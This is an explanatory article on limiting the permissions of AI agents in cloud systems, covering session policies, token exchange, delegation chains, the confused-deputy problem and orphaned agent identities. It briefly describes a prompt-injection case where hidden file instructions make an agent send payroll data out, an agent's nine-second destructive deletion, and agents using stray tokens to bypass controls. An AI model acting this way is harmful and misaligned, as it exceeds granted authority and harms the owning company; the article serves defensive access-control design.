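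The attacker had extracted the token from an automated build in which AWS's build service ran code submitted from outside. Such a service needs to read the source code and be notified when it changes. A token without write permission could not have been used to alter the extension. AWS (2025) now recommends that customers review these write permissions and revoke them "unless absolutely necessary". Once the token had leaked, its excess permission was enough for the attacker to alter the extension, without an agent choosing to do anything. After a later flaw in the filters that decide who can start a build, AWS (2026) checked all its open-source repositories for the same mistake.

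### Session policies and boundaries

On AWS, the engineer can narrow permissions most precisely by giving each of the agent's tools its own session policy. When the agent uses its reporting tool, its code takes on a role with a session policy that allows only reading. AWS's sample code does this with a ready-made read-only policy and a one-hour session. The Monday run then has 40 pairs instead of 110, and the log clean-up can have a session that allows deletion only in the log bucket.

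Someone has to write and maintain these session policies, and the company has to control the code of either the agent or the MCP server. With a ready-made coding assistant and MCP server, the engineer can choose a role but can't add a session policy to each call. And if a general-purpose tool can use the broader role directly, the session policy doesn't limit what the agent can do.

Clearing a finished project's bucket is harder because the code must name the right bucket in the session policy. If it copies the name from the model's request, the policy will allow whichever bucket the model chose, even if it's the wrong one. The name has to come from somewhere the model can't change, such as the colleague's original ticket.

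The security team attaches a permission boundary to the role, and it applies however the agent reaches AWS, without cooperation from the agent or its developer. This works well for a role that only the agent uses, but on a role shared with the engineer, the boundary would restrict her too. AWS offers a partial solution for agents that use its hosted MCP servers, which mark each request they forward. A policy can block marked deletions without blocking the engineer's own. Commands that the agent runs in a terminal carry no mark, so the policy doesn't stop them.

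A boundary stays the same for every run, so it is suited to blocking actions that no run should take. For other actions, a fixed limit sometimes blocks legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a strict list of allowed actions on simulated banking tasks with two current models. With no attack, the list cut task completion from 100% to 80% on both models because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. The attacks failed even without the list, although it did block seven calls that they had provoked. The test was small, with 20 pairs of task and attack in each condition, but the storage agent would have the same problem the first time it needed a project bucket that wasn't on its list.

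### Permission for the length of a task

Instead of holding permission to delete all the time, the agent could request it for each clean-up and lose it afterwards. Parkinson and colleagues propose a detailed version of this. The agent has a small permanent set of permissions and borrows others from a separate service, within limits that its owner sets. A more powerful permission has a shorter maximum loan. In their example, the agent can borrow permission to read for 60 minutes and to write for 20. Borrowing also uses up a budget that refills over time, at a rate of:

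*cost per minute = s × the sum of (h × w) over all borrowed permissions*

Here *w* is a permission's power, 1 for reading and 3 for writing, and *h* starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The multiplier *s* is 1 / (1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session has already reached. If the owner forbids combining untrusted text, private data and a way to change or send things outside, *s* is 1.5 for a session with one of the three and 3 for a session with two, and the service blocks the third.

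The agent can see these costs when it plans. In the paper's example, an agent repairing a failed build borrows read permission for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute, which costs 9 units. It then borrows read and write permission for six minutes at about 14 units a minute, which costs 84. The total is 93 units, compared with 240 if it had borrowed both permissions for 20 minutes at the start. These numbers come from a simulation built to explain the idea, so they don't show whether real models would respond to the costs.

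Temporary permission suits an agent with varying needs better than a fixed role does, since the storage agent could borrow permission to delete only in the bucket it is about to clear. It might still delete the wrong files while it has that permission. A time limit gives little protection against a quick mistake, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for each one. Their guarantees also require every credential to pass through the lending service, so an agent that found a token in a forgotten file could bypass them.

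People tend to approve AI agents' permission requests. Users of one coding agent accept 93% of its prompts, according to its vendor. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a system trained to predict users' decisions about their data instead. It was right 94.4% of the time when it was confident, and 66.9% when it had no record of the user's earlier choices. Even its confident predictions were wrong about one time in 18, which may be acceptable for sharing a calendar entry but is a high error rate for deleting company files.

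### Policies based on past use

A company can also let the agent run for a while, check which permissions it used and remove the rest. This is attractive because the records already exist and nobody has to predict which permissions the agent will need. Cloud tools that recommend removing unused access work in much the same way.

When an agent's needs vary, a longer observation period reduces failures but leaves the agent with more surplus permissions. After four weeks of Monday reports and one log clean-up, the storage agent would keep 41 pairs, and the first request to clear a finished project would fail. After a year, it might have cleared a dozen project buckets, and it would keep permission to delete in all of them even though those projects are over.

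Past use also includes past mistakes. If the agent wrongly deleted files from a marketing bucket in March, a policy based on its records would allow it to do so again. Parkinson and colleagues similarly argue that frequent borrowing shows that an agent needs a permission, but not that it can safely hold that permission permanently. They would have the owner decide whether to add or remove each permanent permission. The records are therefore useful for finding permissions to review, but a poor basis for deciding whether the agent should have them.

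### Permissions derived from the task

Several research systems try to work out the right permissions from the task. *Progent* (2025) has a language model write a policy for each task and update it as the work proceeds. When *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested Progent with human-written policies against prompt injection, no attack succeeded. The agent completed 59.7% of its banking tasks and 88.5% of its office tasks while under attack, and some of the tasks probably failed for reasons unrelated to the policies. The test shows that Progent can enforce a good policy, but it did not test whether a model can write one.

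Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested the prediction step on an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions, each weighted from 1 to 3 by risk. Compared with giving every task all 15 permissions, limiting tasks to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted total. Adding a small language model that read each task and predicted which permissions it needed raised the reduction to 84.4%.

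However, 23% of the 100 test tasks lost at least one permission they needed. The 84.4% figure includes these wrong removals, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed and grant few unnecessary ones, and no version did both. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, left only 11% of tasks short, but it granted unnecessary permissions to 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model at the same settings. The storage agent's engineer would face the same trade-off, and if narrowing permissions failed one time in four, she would soon be tempted to restore the old role.

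Another approach is to train the agent to use fewer of its permissions. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model this way and reduced its use of excess authority by 6.99 percentage points in a 400-task study. They recommend using this training alongside permission checks, not instead of them.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most exact of these systems. An ordinary OAuth permission might let an agent transfer any amount of money to any recipient. In this system, each online service uses a language model once to translate the user's task into a short program, which conventional software turns into rules. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of her balance at one bank from an account at another. If the first bank reports a balance of $400, the second accepts a $100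 payment to that bank but asks the user about a $101 payment. The first bank signs the balance so that the agent can't change it.

The researchers tested 100 tasks whose wording gave every necessary detail. All 100 ran without interrupting the user, and the system stopped all 634 calls that departed from a task. With the original wording, which was sometimes vaguer, the system still stopped all 634 calls, but only 71 tasks ran without a question to the user. The translation cost an average of $0.002 to $0.038 per task, depending on the model, and each service has to pay for its own. A larger obstacle is that every service the agent uses would have to adopt the system.

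Sharma and colleagues treat vague instructions as a separate problem, which an agent could solve by first confirming the details with the user. For the storage agent, vague instructions are much of the problem. An instruction to remove storage nobody needs doesn't specify a bucket, a file or an age, so the system would have to ask about the deletions. The engineer uses an agent because she can't list the files in advance, and for the same reason nobody can derive an exact permission from her instruction. When her instruction is this vague, she still needs cruder protections, mainly a boundary that blocks deletion in the production buckets and a period in which she can recover deleted files.

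## Separate identities for agents, and how they act on a person's behalf

A boundary that blocks deletion in the production buckets is practical only if the cloud provider can distinguish the storage agent from the engineer. The company therefore has to decide whose identity the agent uses, which determines how much the storage service can tell about who sent each request.

| Whose credentials the agent uses | What the storage service can establish | What it can't establish |
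|---|---|---|
| The engineer's | Her account and her permissions | Whether she or a program made the request |
| A service account shared by several programs | The account | Which program made the request, and for whom |
| Its own | Which agent made the request | For whom, unless the token also names a person |

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) recommends replacing impersonation with delegation. The paper was written for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for signing in online. In impersonation, an agent acts under a person's identity. A service can't apply a stricter rule to the agent than to the person, because nothing in the request distinguishes them. In delegation, the agent acts for the person under its own identity, and the token identifies both.

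A shared service account separates software from people, so the company can restrict the software without restricting the employee, but like any shared role, it has excess permissions. An agent with its own identity can have its own policy. This helps a lot with the Monday report, which is the agent's own routine work. It helps less when five colleagues ask the same agent for different things, because the storage service still can't identify which colleague the agent is working for.

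Impersonation is hardest to avoid on a laptop, where a coding assistant can use the developer's existing credentials. Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, proposes a way to distinguish the assistant's actions from the developer's. Coding agents attach labels, called environment variables, to the programs they start. Claude Code, for example, attaches the identifier of its current session. If the company's sign-in service adds this information to the tokens it issues, AWS can include it in the audit log. The method depends on agents identifying themselves, which they generally do. A program that cleared the label could presumably still pass for the developer, so the method is better for record-keeping than for stopping a hostile program.

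### How a running program proves which program it is

If the engineer gives the agent a new name and a key in a file to go with it, anyone who copies the file can use the name too. The alternative is for the platform that runs the program to vouch for it. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is the open standard for this, and SPIRE is software that implements it. With SPIRE, the process goes roughly like this:

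1. An administrator registers a description of the program, such as the software package it runs from, and the name it should receive, such as `spiffe://example.com/agents/storage`.
2. The program starts and asks a helper on the same machine for a credential. It presents no secret.
3. The helper has already proved which machine it is on, for example with a document that AWS signs for each virtual server. It now asks the operating system which program is calling and compares the answer with the administrator's description.
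4. If they match, the program receives a short-lived credential with its name in it. The helper replaces the credential before it expires.

The credential can be an X.509 certificate or a JSON Web Token (JWT). A program that uses a certificate must prove on each connection that it holds the matching private key. A JWT is signed text, and anyone who copies it can usually use it until it expires.

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four things people may mean by an agent's identity. For the storage agent, they are the language model, which thousands of other agents also use; the configuration, meaning its instructions and tools; the copy now running on a particular machine; and the authority the engineer gave it. SPIFFE identifies the running copy. If one of the engineer's colleagues rewrites instructions that the program loads after it starts, the platform keeps issuing the same name. A company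 could add a digital fingerprint of the instructions to the description it checks, but this wouldn't detect an instruction hidden in a document the agent reads later.

### What Microsoft, Google and AWS issue

In Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a blueprint is a template for one kind of agent, such as a storage clean-up agent. A company can create many agent identities from it, perhaps one for each department. Only the blueprint has credentials. When the marketing department's agent needs access, the service running it signs in as the blueprint and receives a token that it can exchange for another in the agent's name. The company can give each agent identity different permissions, and name an owner and a sponsor for it, while protecting only one set of credentials. But a thief with those credentials could act as any agent made from the blueprint. An agent can also have a linked user account for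 services, such as email, that expect a user.

An agent on Google Cloud's managed agent runtime can have its own principal, in the SPIFFE format. Administrators grant roles to it directly, as they would to a person. The identity belongs to one deployed agent, and other principals can't act as it, though they can be allowed to act as a service account. Google also ties the agent's access tokens to a certificate, so a copied token doesn't work from another machine.

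AWS built separate identities for agents in two stages. Its *Understanding workload identities* describes an identity record in AgentCore that stays the same wherever the agent runs, and whether it uses an AWS role, an OAuth token or another company's API key. AWS says that AgentCore keeps these records in a central directory, alongside a vault for users' tokens, and that an agent can use a person's token only when acting for that person. But the agent uses its execution role to reach AWS's own storage, so two agents with the same role had the same permissions and looked much alike to the storage service.

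On 1 December 2026, at its re:Invent conference, AWS announced IAM for Agents. Every agent and sub-agent will receive a verifiable identity with its own credentials, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). inside-it.ch's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* presents this as an alternative to agents working with an employee's permissions. Writing the next day in *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026), KBY Technologies could find no price, general release date or explanation of how the new identities would relate to the roles companies already use.

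Other reports that week described a preview that is probably the same product, although they don't name it. *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026) reports that AWS compares a program's actual surroundings with a template and then issues a SPIFFE credential. A JWT lasts at most an hour. A certificate lasts 12 hours by default, but an administrator can shorten that to one hour. The preview is free and supports AgentCore and Amazon's service for running containers (packaged programs).

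Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* adds that the preview lets companies distinguish agents that share one role, which implies that the identities sit on top of roles. KBY Technologies had warned that in that case an agent under a broad role keeps the role's access, whatever its identity is called. But companies can also use the new identities in access policies, so an administrator could deny deletion to the storage agent alone without changing the shared role, though someone would have to write that rule.

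Neither report gives a release date or a price after the preview. They also don't explain how sub-agents get their identities. A platform that identifies running programs can't by itself distinguish two agents inside one program, and agents often start sub-agents inside their own program. The supported cases don't include agents running on a laptop.

### A token that names two parties

None of these identities shows who asked for the work. Suppose the engineer opens the storage agent's web page on a Thursday afternoon and asks it to clear old files from the log bucket. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2020, lets the agent obtain a token for that request:

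1. The engineer signs in with her company's identity provider, and the web page receives a token that identifies her.
2. The page passes her request and her token to the agent.
3. The agent gets its own credential from the platform it runs on.
4. The agent sends both to the issuer, usually the identity provider's token service. It specifies which service it wants to call and which permissions it needs there.
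5. The issuer verifies both credentials. It then applies the company's rules about whether this agent may act for this person, and with which permissions.
6. The issuer returns a new token that names both of them and expires within minutes.
7. The agent presents this token with its request to delete files.

The contents of the new token might look like this, with the issuer's signature attached separately:

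```json
{
  "iss": "login.example",
  "aud": "storage-gateway.example",
  "sub": "engineer@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://example.com/agents/storage" },
  "scope": "logs:read logs:delete",
  "iat": 1796310000,
  "exp": 1796310600
}
```

The subject, `sub`, is the person whose authority the agent is using, and the actor, `act`, is the agent. The audience, `aud`, is the only service that should accept the token. The two numbers at the end are the issue and expiry times, in seconds since the start of 1970, so the token is valid for ten minutes.

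The standard also allows an issuer to leave out the `act` field. The storage gateway then receives a token that names only the engineer, so the same exchange can produce impersonation. Many ordinary OAuth tokens include an identifier for the application, but South considers this uninformative because it doesn't distinguish agents from other software.

The receiving service has to be able to use the token. AWS's storage service takes requests signed with AWS credentials, so the engineer's company needs a gateway in between. JFrog's *Propagating User Identity From AI Agents to Your Tools* describes one, AWS's AgentCore Gateway, which checks the user's token when a request arrives and then obtains whatever credential the target needs, if necessary by an exchange like the one above. For older systems, South suggests that a gateway could swap the token for a simple API key. The system then receives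 only the key, so the gateway has to apply the limits and record the two names itself.

Much of this already works inside a single company when the user is present. South regards OAuth as adequate for an assistant that looks things up in a company's customer database and updates its project software, because one identity provider covers the people, the agent and the tools. However, at the time of the paper, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specified how an agent authenticates to an MCP server but not how that server should authenticate to the service behind it, and developers often wrote their own solutions.

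### Authority that shrinks at each handover

When an agent passes work to another agent, the second should never gain a permission that the first didn't have. If *S(n)* is the set of permissions after *n* handovers, the rule is:

*S(n+1) ⊆ S(n)*

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the left-hand set is also in the right-hand set. The sets may be equal, but least privilege usually means granting a smaller set at each handover. AWS endorses a version of the rule for the first handover. KBY Technologies quotes AWS as saying that an agent should have "no more access than the person it's working for".

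Suppose the engineer can read, write and delete in all 40 buckets, and asks the storage agent to clean up after two finished projects. The storage agent hands the deletion to a clean-up agent, which asks a checking agent whether copies of the first project's files exist elsewhere in the same bucket.

| Set | Who holds it | Permissions | Action-and-bucket pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| S(0) | The engineer | Read, write and delete in 40 buckets | 120 |
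| S(1) | The storage agent | Read in 40 buckets, delete in 30 | 70 |
| S(2) | The clean-up agent | Read and delete in 2 project buckets | 4 |
| S(3) | The checking agent | Read in 1 project bucket | 1 |

At each step, the next agent gets only the permissions that the previous holder had and passed on, and that the next agent is itself allowed to use. If the checking agent's own role also lets it read the payroll bucket, it can't use that permission here, because the clean-up agent never had it.

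The rule can also block legitimate work. Suppose the checking agent finds no copy and asks to write one to the archive before the deletion. The clean-up agent can't grant this, and neither can the storage agent, which has no permission to write, so the request has to go back to the engineer. That is probably right, but she has to be available, and the software has to be able to pass the request up three levels.

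Someone also has to enforce the rule. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange can record a chain by placing one `act` field inside another, so the final token could list all three agents. But under the standard, the receiving service must base its decision on the person, the current agent and the token's other main fields, and treat earlier agents as information only. The issuer's own rules determine whether the permissions shrink. Otsuka and colleagues identify the lack of a deployed standard for verifying such chains as the central accountability gap.

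Some token formats have this narrowing of permissions built in. Macaroons, which Google researchers introduced in 2014, let anyone who holds a token add restrictions to it without contacting the issuer, and no later holder can remove those restrictions. The clean-up agent could add "this bucket only" and pass the token on. However, the service that receives the token must support the format, and the cloud providers' own access systems are mostly built for other kinds of token.

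Comparing sets of permissions also works poorly for quantities. If the storage agent may delete 1,000 files and gives five helpers the same limit, each helper has no more authority than the agent, but together they can delete 5,000. The limit holds only if the agent divides it among the helpers or a central service counts deletions across all of them. The rule applies only to authority passed down the chain, not to an agent's own role or to a token it found in a file, as happened at PocketOS.

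### The confused deputy

In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that turns source code into software, which had overwritten its owner's billing records. The compiler had permission to write in the system directory that held the billing file because it recorded usage statistics there. A user who had no right to change the billing file told the compiler to save some output under that file's name. Hardy called this the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a program to use its wide rights on behalf of a person who lacks them.

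An agent can easily become a confused deputy, a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them, because it takes requests in ordinary language. A contractor with access to one project bucket might ask the storage agent which payroll files are largest and what is in them. If the agent reads storage under its own identity, the storage service checks the agent's permissions rather than the contractor's and allows the request. Giving the agent its own identity does not make this harder and may give a false sense of safety.

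The usual remedy is to allow only what both parties may do:

*allowed = the user's rights ∩ the agent's rights*

The contractor can read one bucket, while the agent can read 40 and delete data in 30. The only permission they share is reading the project bucket, so the storage service refuses the payroll request however the contractor words it. If the engineer asks, all 70 of the agent's permissions apply, because she has them too.

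This check should take place outside the agent, because a persuasive message can change what a language model does but can't change a rule in a separate service. AWS describes a company whose sales and finance departments use the same agent through the same chat window. Sales staff need contracts and prices, while finance staff need invoices and payment records. Systems outside the agent keep the two kinds of data apart using the identity of whoever is asking, and the agent's own code contains no logic for this.

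The overlap solves Hardy's original problem, in which the user lacked the right, but it doesn't protect a user who has the right. The engineer might ask the agent to summarize a folder in which one file contains hidden instructions to send the payroll data to an outside address. She and the agent are both allowed to read that data, so the check on reading succeeds, and the attacker uses her rights through the agent. Delegation may even be riskier than giving the agent its own narrow identity, if the company lets the agent have all her permissions and sets no other limit.

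The agent's output can also reach people with fewer rights. Suppose it writes a report for the engineer, who can read everything, and posts it in a channel that the contractor also reads. Each request was legitimate when the agent made it. South recommends matching an agent's permissions to those of the people who will receive its output, and reports that no popular protocol supports an agent shared by a whole team. For the shared channel, it would be safest to limit the agent to the rights that all members have in common. In a large channel that could leave almost nothing, so it would probably be better for the agent to send detailed reports privately. The same problem arises if an agent remembers earlier conversations and answers the contractor using something it read for the engineer last week.

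### When no user is present

The Monday report runs early in the morning, when the engineer is asleep and any token from her last session has expired. There is no current user token to exchange, so the company has to choose among three imperfect arrangements.

The agent can act only as itself, with its own permissions. This accurately reflects how the report runs, since nobody asked for this particular run. But the user's permissions then don't limit what the agent can do, so the agent's own limits need to be strict.

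The agent can also use a permission that the engineer granted earlier. AWS's IAM Credential Broker, which entered preview on 29 November 2026, does this for outside services such as Snowflake and Salesforce. According to ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場* (2026), the user approves access once, and the broker then renews the tokens in the background. The agent receives only short-lived tokens, and when it acts for a user it has only that user's rights. Access decisions therefore still take both the agent and the user into account, and long-lived secrets stay out of the agent's code. However, one approval covers every later run. The engineer may have had ten old drafts in mind when she approved access, and the broker cannot check whether a task the following spring is the one she meant.

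Finally, the agent can ask the user for approval through Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard. CIBA sends a request to the user's phone while the agent waits or continues with other work. The request can include a short message such as "delete 412 files from the log bucket", so the user can understand it without remembering the task. To get the result, the agent checks repeatedly, or the issuer either notifies it that a decision is ready or sends the token directly.

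Otsuka and colleagues object that this can't keep up with autonomous agents. South, whose paper recommends CIBA, also expects people to face thousands of requests and start approving them by reflex. The objection is sound for an agent that makes hundreds of decisions an hour, but weak for a monthly clean-up. The storage agent could read and report under its own identity every Monday and wait for the engineer's approval before each monthly deletion, which would mean about twelve decisions a year.

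### When the agent leaves the company's systems

SPIFFE depends on a platform that can inspect the program. When the storage agent calls another company's archive service, that company can verify the signature on the agent's credential if the two companies have exchanged signing keys. But it can't inspect the machine or check what the administrator at the agent's company wrote in the description, so it has to trust that company's procedures.

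An agent can use its identity from one provider with an outside service when administrators there have already decided which outside identities to accept and what each may do. Microsoft's *Amazon Web Services Federation* describes how an agent on AWS can identify itself with SPIFFE and then exchange its AWS-side credentials for an Entra token. AWS offers a more general version, with short-lived tokens that its customers' programs can present to many outside services instead of a stored password.

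Agents are attractive partly because they can find and use services that nobody arranged beforehand. To allow this, MCP originally let any agent register with any server automatically. South calls this a critical flaw for high-security settings because it creates large numbers of clients with no link to a developer, company or other accountable party. Under one proposed replacement, each client would publish a description of itself at a web address its maker controls, for the server to fetch and check. That would link the software to a website, but it wouldn't show whether the engineer had authorised the request.

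Web Bot Auth, a protocol under development at the IETF, has the same limit. Agents sign their requests to websites so that a site can verify which provider an agent comes from. As Biometric Update points out, the signature doesn't establish whether the user authorised a particular action. A shop could confirm that an order came through a well-known company's agent and still not know whether the customer wanted 2 chairs or 200.

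The shrinking rule also becomes harder to apply. Inside one company, the issuer can compare two sets of permissions because they use the same names for actions and buckets. If the archive company has a single permission called "manage records", somebody must decide whether it falls within "delete in the log bucket". It probably doesn't, because it may also include sharing records. In an IETF design for carrying identity across organisations, the first company's issuer produces a token for the second company's issuer, which then issues its own. This passes on the requester's identity, but each company still has to work out how the other's permissions correspond to its own.

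### How far the standards have come

The pieces are at very different stages. The first three rows below follow Otsuka and colleagues' April 2026 assessment, and some drafts may have advanced since the dates shown.

| Work | What it would provide | State |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE, with the IETF's WIMSE group on identity for running programs | A verified name for a running program, but no permissions | In production use |
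| OAuth 2.0 (IETF) | Delegation from a person to one agent | In wide use; weak on longer chains and work across companies |
| AIMS, a draft submitted to the IETF | A design for agents that combines existing standards and covers two-party credentials and the agent's life cycle | April 2026: important security sections unwritten |
| Web Bot Auth (IETF) | Proof of which provider an agent comes from | December 2026: under development |
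| AuthZEN (OpenID Foundation) | A common way for a gateway to ask a separate service for an access decision | October 2025: under development |
| OpenID Connect for Agents | A proposed standard for describing agents in sign-in tokens | October 2025: proposal |
| An agent extension to SCIM, the standard for creating and removing user accounts | Agents as accounts that companies manage centrally | October 2025: experimental draft |

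The US standards agency NIST also has a project on agent identity, which was at the concept paper stage in the April 2026 survey. Proving a program's identity within one company's systems is thus largely solved, but limiting what it may do through a chain of other agents is not. South warns that vendors are building their own agent identity systems, which have little ability to work together. A company that uses Microsoft, Google and AWS could end up giving the storage agent three identities, each correct in its own cloud. AWS and Google both use the SPIFFE format, which reduces this risk for names but doesn't create a common way to state permissions.

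### Whether agents need a new kind of identity

People who design these systems disagree about whether an agent is just another program. If it is, companies can give it a workload identity, the established kind for running software, and use OAuth for delegation. The AIMS draft takes roughly this approach. Others think agents differ so much from both people and ordinary software that they need a new kind of identity. Otsuka and colleagues argue this most fully, and conclude that designers can't create it by extending the systems built for people.

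The argument rests on four differences between people and agents. A person has a body, while an agent consists of model weights, instructions and credentials, all of which someone can change. An agent's working context often resets, so it doesn't persist as a person does. Its behaviour is too unpredictable to identify it as reliably as fingerprints identify a person. It also has no legal standing of its own, only what a person or organisation delegates to it.

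These differences are mainly reasons not to treat agents like human employees. Ordinary software also lacks a body and legal standing, its instructions change with every update, and copies of it start and stop all day. SPIFFE was designed for software like this, and it is the only standard in the survey's table rated "available". The main remaining difference between an agent and a backup job is the agent's unpredictable behaviour, which an identity system can't remove and which has to be handled by other means.

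South takes a position in between. The paper says that an agent calling an outside service acts as a client application, so developers' established practices for OAuth and similar technologies are a good starting point. According to the paper, companies will most likely use enhanced service accounts in the near term. These are workload identities with added details such as the agent's model, provider and version. A service could then, for example, refuse deletions from an outdated model. For agents that act for a person, the paper describes an identity derived from the user's session. For agents that move among companies, it discusses networks of mutual trust and identities whose keys the agent controls.

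The added details would help, but the agent's operator supplies them, and a service in another company can check who signed them more easily than whether they are true. They also leave out much of what shapes the agent's behaviour, including its current instructions and the documents it has just read.

Delegation is the stronger argument for something new. Ordinary programs also call one another in chains, but a programmer has usually decided beforehand which program calls which, and an administrator can set the permissions for each link. An agent may choose its helpers during the task, give them instructions in ordinary language and involve a company that its owner has never dealt with. Existing standards provide a way to name the participants in such a chain, but no agreed way to prove that each handover narrowed the authority or that the final request still serves the original purpose.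 Otsuka and colleagues list this second problem, verifying intent, among the gaps that no current technology resolves.

The storage agent probably doesn't need a new kind of identity while it works within one company. Existing technology can cover its requests with a SPIFFE name, a token that also names the engineer, and a gateway that enforces the limits on both. If the agent starts using helpers from other companies to sort its archives, a better name won't be enough, because those companies will need evidence that their own systems can check of what the engineer authorised.

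## Who answers for an agent, and who checks why it has access

A token that names the engineer records whose authority the storage agent used for one request. A year later, somebody still has to decide whether the company needs the agent. An employee's manager would handle that kind of question, but for an agent the work is split between two roles. The owner handles the technical side, including the agent's settings and credentials. The sponsor answers for why the agent exists and whether it should keep its access. On a small team the engineer may well hold both roles, which leaves both vacant when she leaves.

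### How software loses its responsible person

An orphaned identity is a non-human identity that still works although no current employee is responsible for it. It can arise without anyone doing anything wrong. When the engineer resigns, the company disables her account on her last day, but the storage agent has its own role and keeps running. Entro Security's *Every Non-Human Identity Has a Human Owner* gives the example of an employee who leaves behind six service accounts, fourteen API keys and an AI agent. Entro sells tools for tracking such identities and the numbers are only an illustration, but any company that disables only the accounts of departing employees will end up with orphaned identities.

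A change of job is harder to notice than a departure. If the engineer moves to the marketing department, her account stays active, so a search for disabled accounts misses her agent. Her name is still on the agent, but she no longer follows what the storage team keeps or why. According to the technical publisher O'Reilly, most non-human identities come from someone who has since changed teams or left. A reorganisation can leave many agents without an effective owner at once if their records name a team that no longer exists.

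Agents can also create other agents. In Microsoft Entra, the blueprint from which a company makes its agents comes with permission to create, update and remove agent identities. Semperis, which sells identity security tools, tried and failed to revoke that permission while the product was in preview. Semperis could create up to 250 agent identities from one blueprint.

When a program creates an agent identity with no user present, Microsoft requires the program to name a sponsor. But a developer may have written the same name into the code for every agent the program creates, so the sponsor may never have heard of a particular agent. The same agent's owner can be another program, because Entra lets an automated service own agents so that it can change or delete them without a person's help.

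### Finding orphans and guessing their owners

To build an inventory, the company first lists every principal it can find, along with each one's keys and OAuth consents. It then compares the names in the owner and sponsor fields with its list of current staff. An agent is an orphan if all its owners and sponsors have left. Rencore, which sells software for governing Microsoft services, counts how many of each agent's owners have deactivated accounts and records which application created the agent.

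Many identities have no useful name on them, so somebody has to infer one from other records. For the storage agent, the clues might be these:

| Record | Whom it points to | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The log entry for creating the agent | The engineer | She may have left, or the entry may name a deployment pipeline |
| The code repository it runs from | The people who change the code | The latest change may be a colleague's spelling correction |
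| The storage it reads | The teams whose files it uses | This agent reads everyone's files |
| The recipients of the Monday report | The people who benefit from its work | They may not know that an agent writes it |
| The account that pays for it | A department | The department may have inherited the bill in a reorganisation |

These clues are more useful together. If the engineer created the agent, her old team maintains the code, and the same team receives the report, the team's current head is a good guess. But the head is only a candidate until she agrees to answer for the agent. If the company writes her name in the field without asking, the agent comes off its list of orphans, but still no one has accepted responsibility for it.

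On the Cloud Security Alliance's five-step scale, a company at the second step knows which credentials exist but not what they reach or who owns them. At the third, it has linked each identity to an owner, a purpose and its actual permissions. The Alliance also warns that inventories go stale, which matters more for agents than for older software because people and programs can create agents so quickly. A coding assistant that borrows a developer's credentials may not appear in the inventory at all, since the cloud provider sees only the developer.

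### What owners, sponsors and managers may do in Entra

The most developed attempt to copy the employee model is Microsoft Entra Agent ID, with which companies can govern agents "just as you do for employees", according to Microsoft. It has three roles for people:

| | Owner | Sponsor | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical holder | A developer or IT administrator | A team lead or product manager | The person to whom the agent's user account reports |
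| Change settings and credentials | Yes | No | No |
| Disable the agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delete the agent | Yes | Yes, but only in a way that others can undo | No |
| Re-enable or restore it | Yes | No | No |
| Request access for it | Yes | Yes | Only for its user account |
| Compulsory? | No | For agent identities and blueprints | No |

The title "manager" is misleading here. An employee's manager usually approves their access and answers for it, but an agent's manager in Entra has the least power of the three roles and can't even switch the agent off. The sponsor is much closer to what most people mean by a manager.

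Microsoft originally listed enabling agents among the sponsor's powers but corrected this in September 2026, according to *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) from Daily.Entra.News, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. The restriction is sensible in an emergency, because a worried product manager can stop an agent but can't restart one that the security team has stopped. At other times it can be inconvenient. A sponsor who switches an agent off for a week to see whether anyone misses it needs an owner or administrator to turn it back on, and the agent may not have an owner.

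It is less clear whether sponsors can appoint other sponsors. Microsoft lists this among their powers in its description of the roles, but its *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* assigns the task to administrators and owners, and Semperis found that sponsors couldn't add new ones. A company that expects departing sponsors to name their successors should first test whether they can.

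The sponsor requirement does not apply to the blueprint principal, the record that represents a blueprint in a particular company's directory, or to the user account that some agents have for services such as email. Neither exception weakens the requirement much, because each agent user account belongs to an agent identity that must have its own sponsor. Microsoft recommends treating that sponsor as the main one.

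In Entra, a user who creates an agent identity through an application without naming a sponsor becomes its sponsor. Entra exempts administrators so that they don't become responsible for every agent they set up for other people. The default is reasonable at first, since the creator knows more about the agent than anyone else, but it also relies on the person whose departure is most likely to leave the agent with nobody responsible for it.

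A group can also be a sponsor, and then every member has the sponsor's powers. In May 2026, Microsoft limited new group sponsors to Microsoft 365 groups and dynamic groups (Microsoft, 2026). Entra chooses a dynamic group's members using details in each person's record. A dynamic group for "everyone in storage operations" would still be the sponsor after the engineer moved to marketing, though a change can take up to 24 hours to take effect. But if ten people receive the same warning about an agent, each may reasonably assume that someone else is dealing with it.

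### When the sponsor leaves

Microsoft says that when a sponsor leaves the company, Entra automatically passes her agents to her manager. Elsewhere, Microsoft lists the transfer as a task that an administrator adds to a workflow for people who leave or change jobs. *Control 2.26*, part of a published framework for governing agents, offers a way to reconcile the two by treating the automatic transfer as a built-in default and adding a workflow. That workflow warns the manager and any co-sponsors and opens a task to find a suitable replacement.

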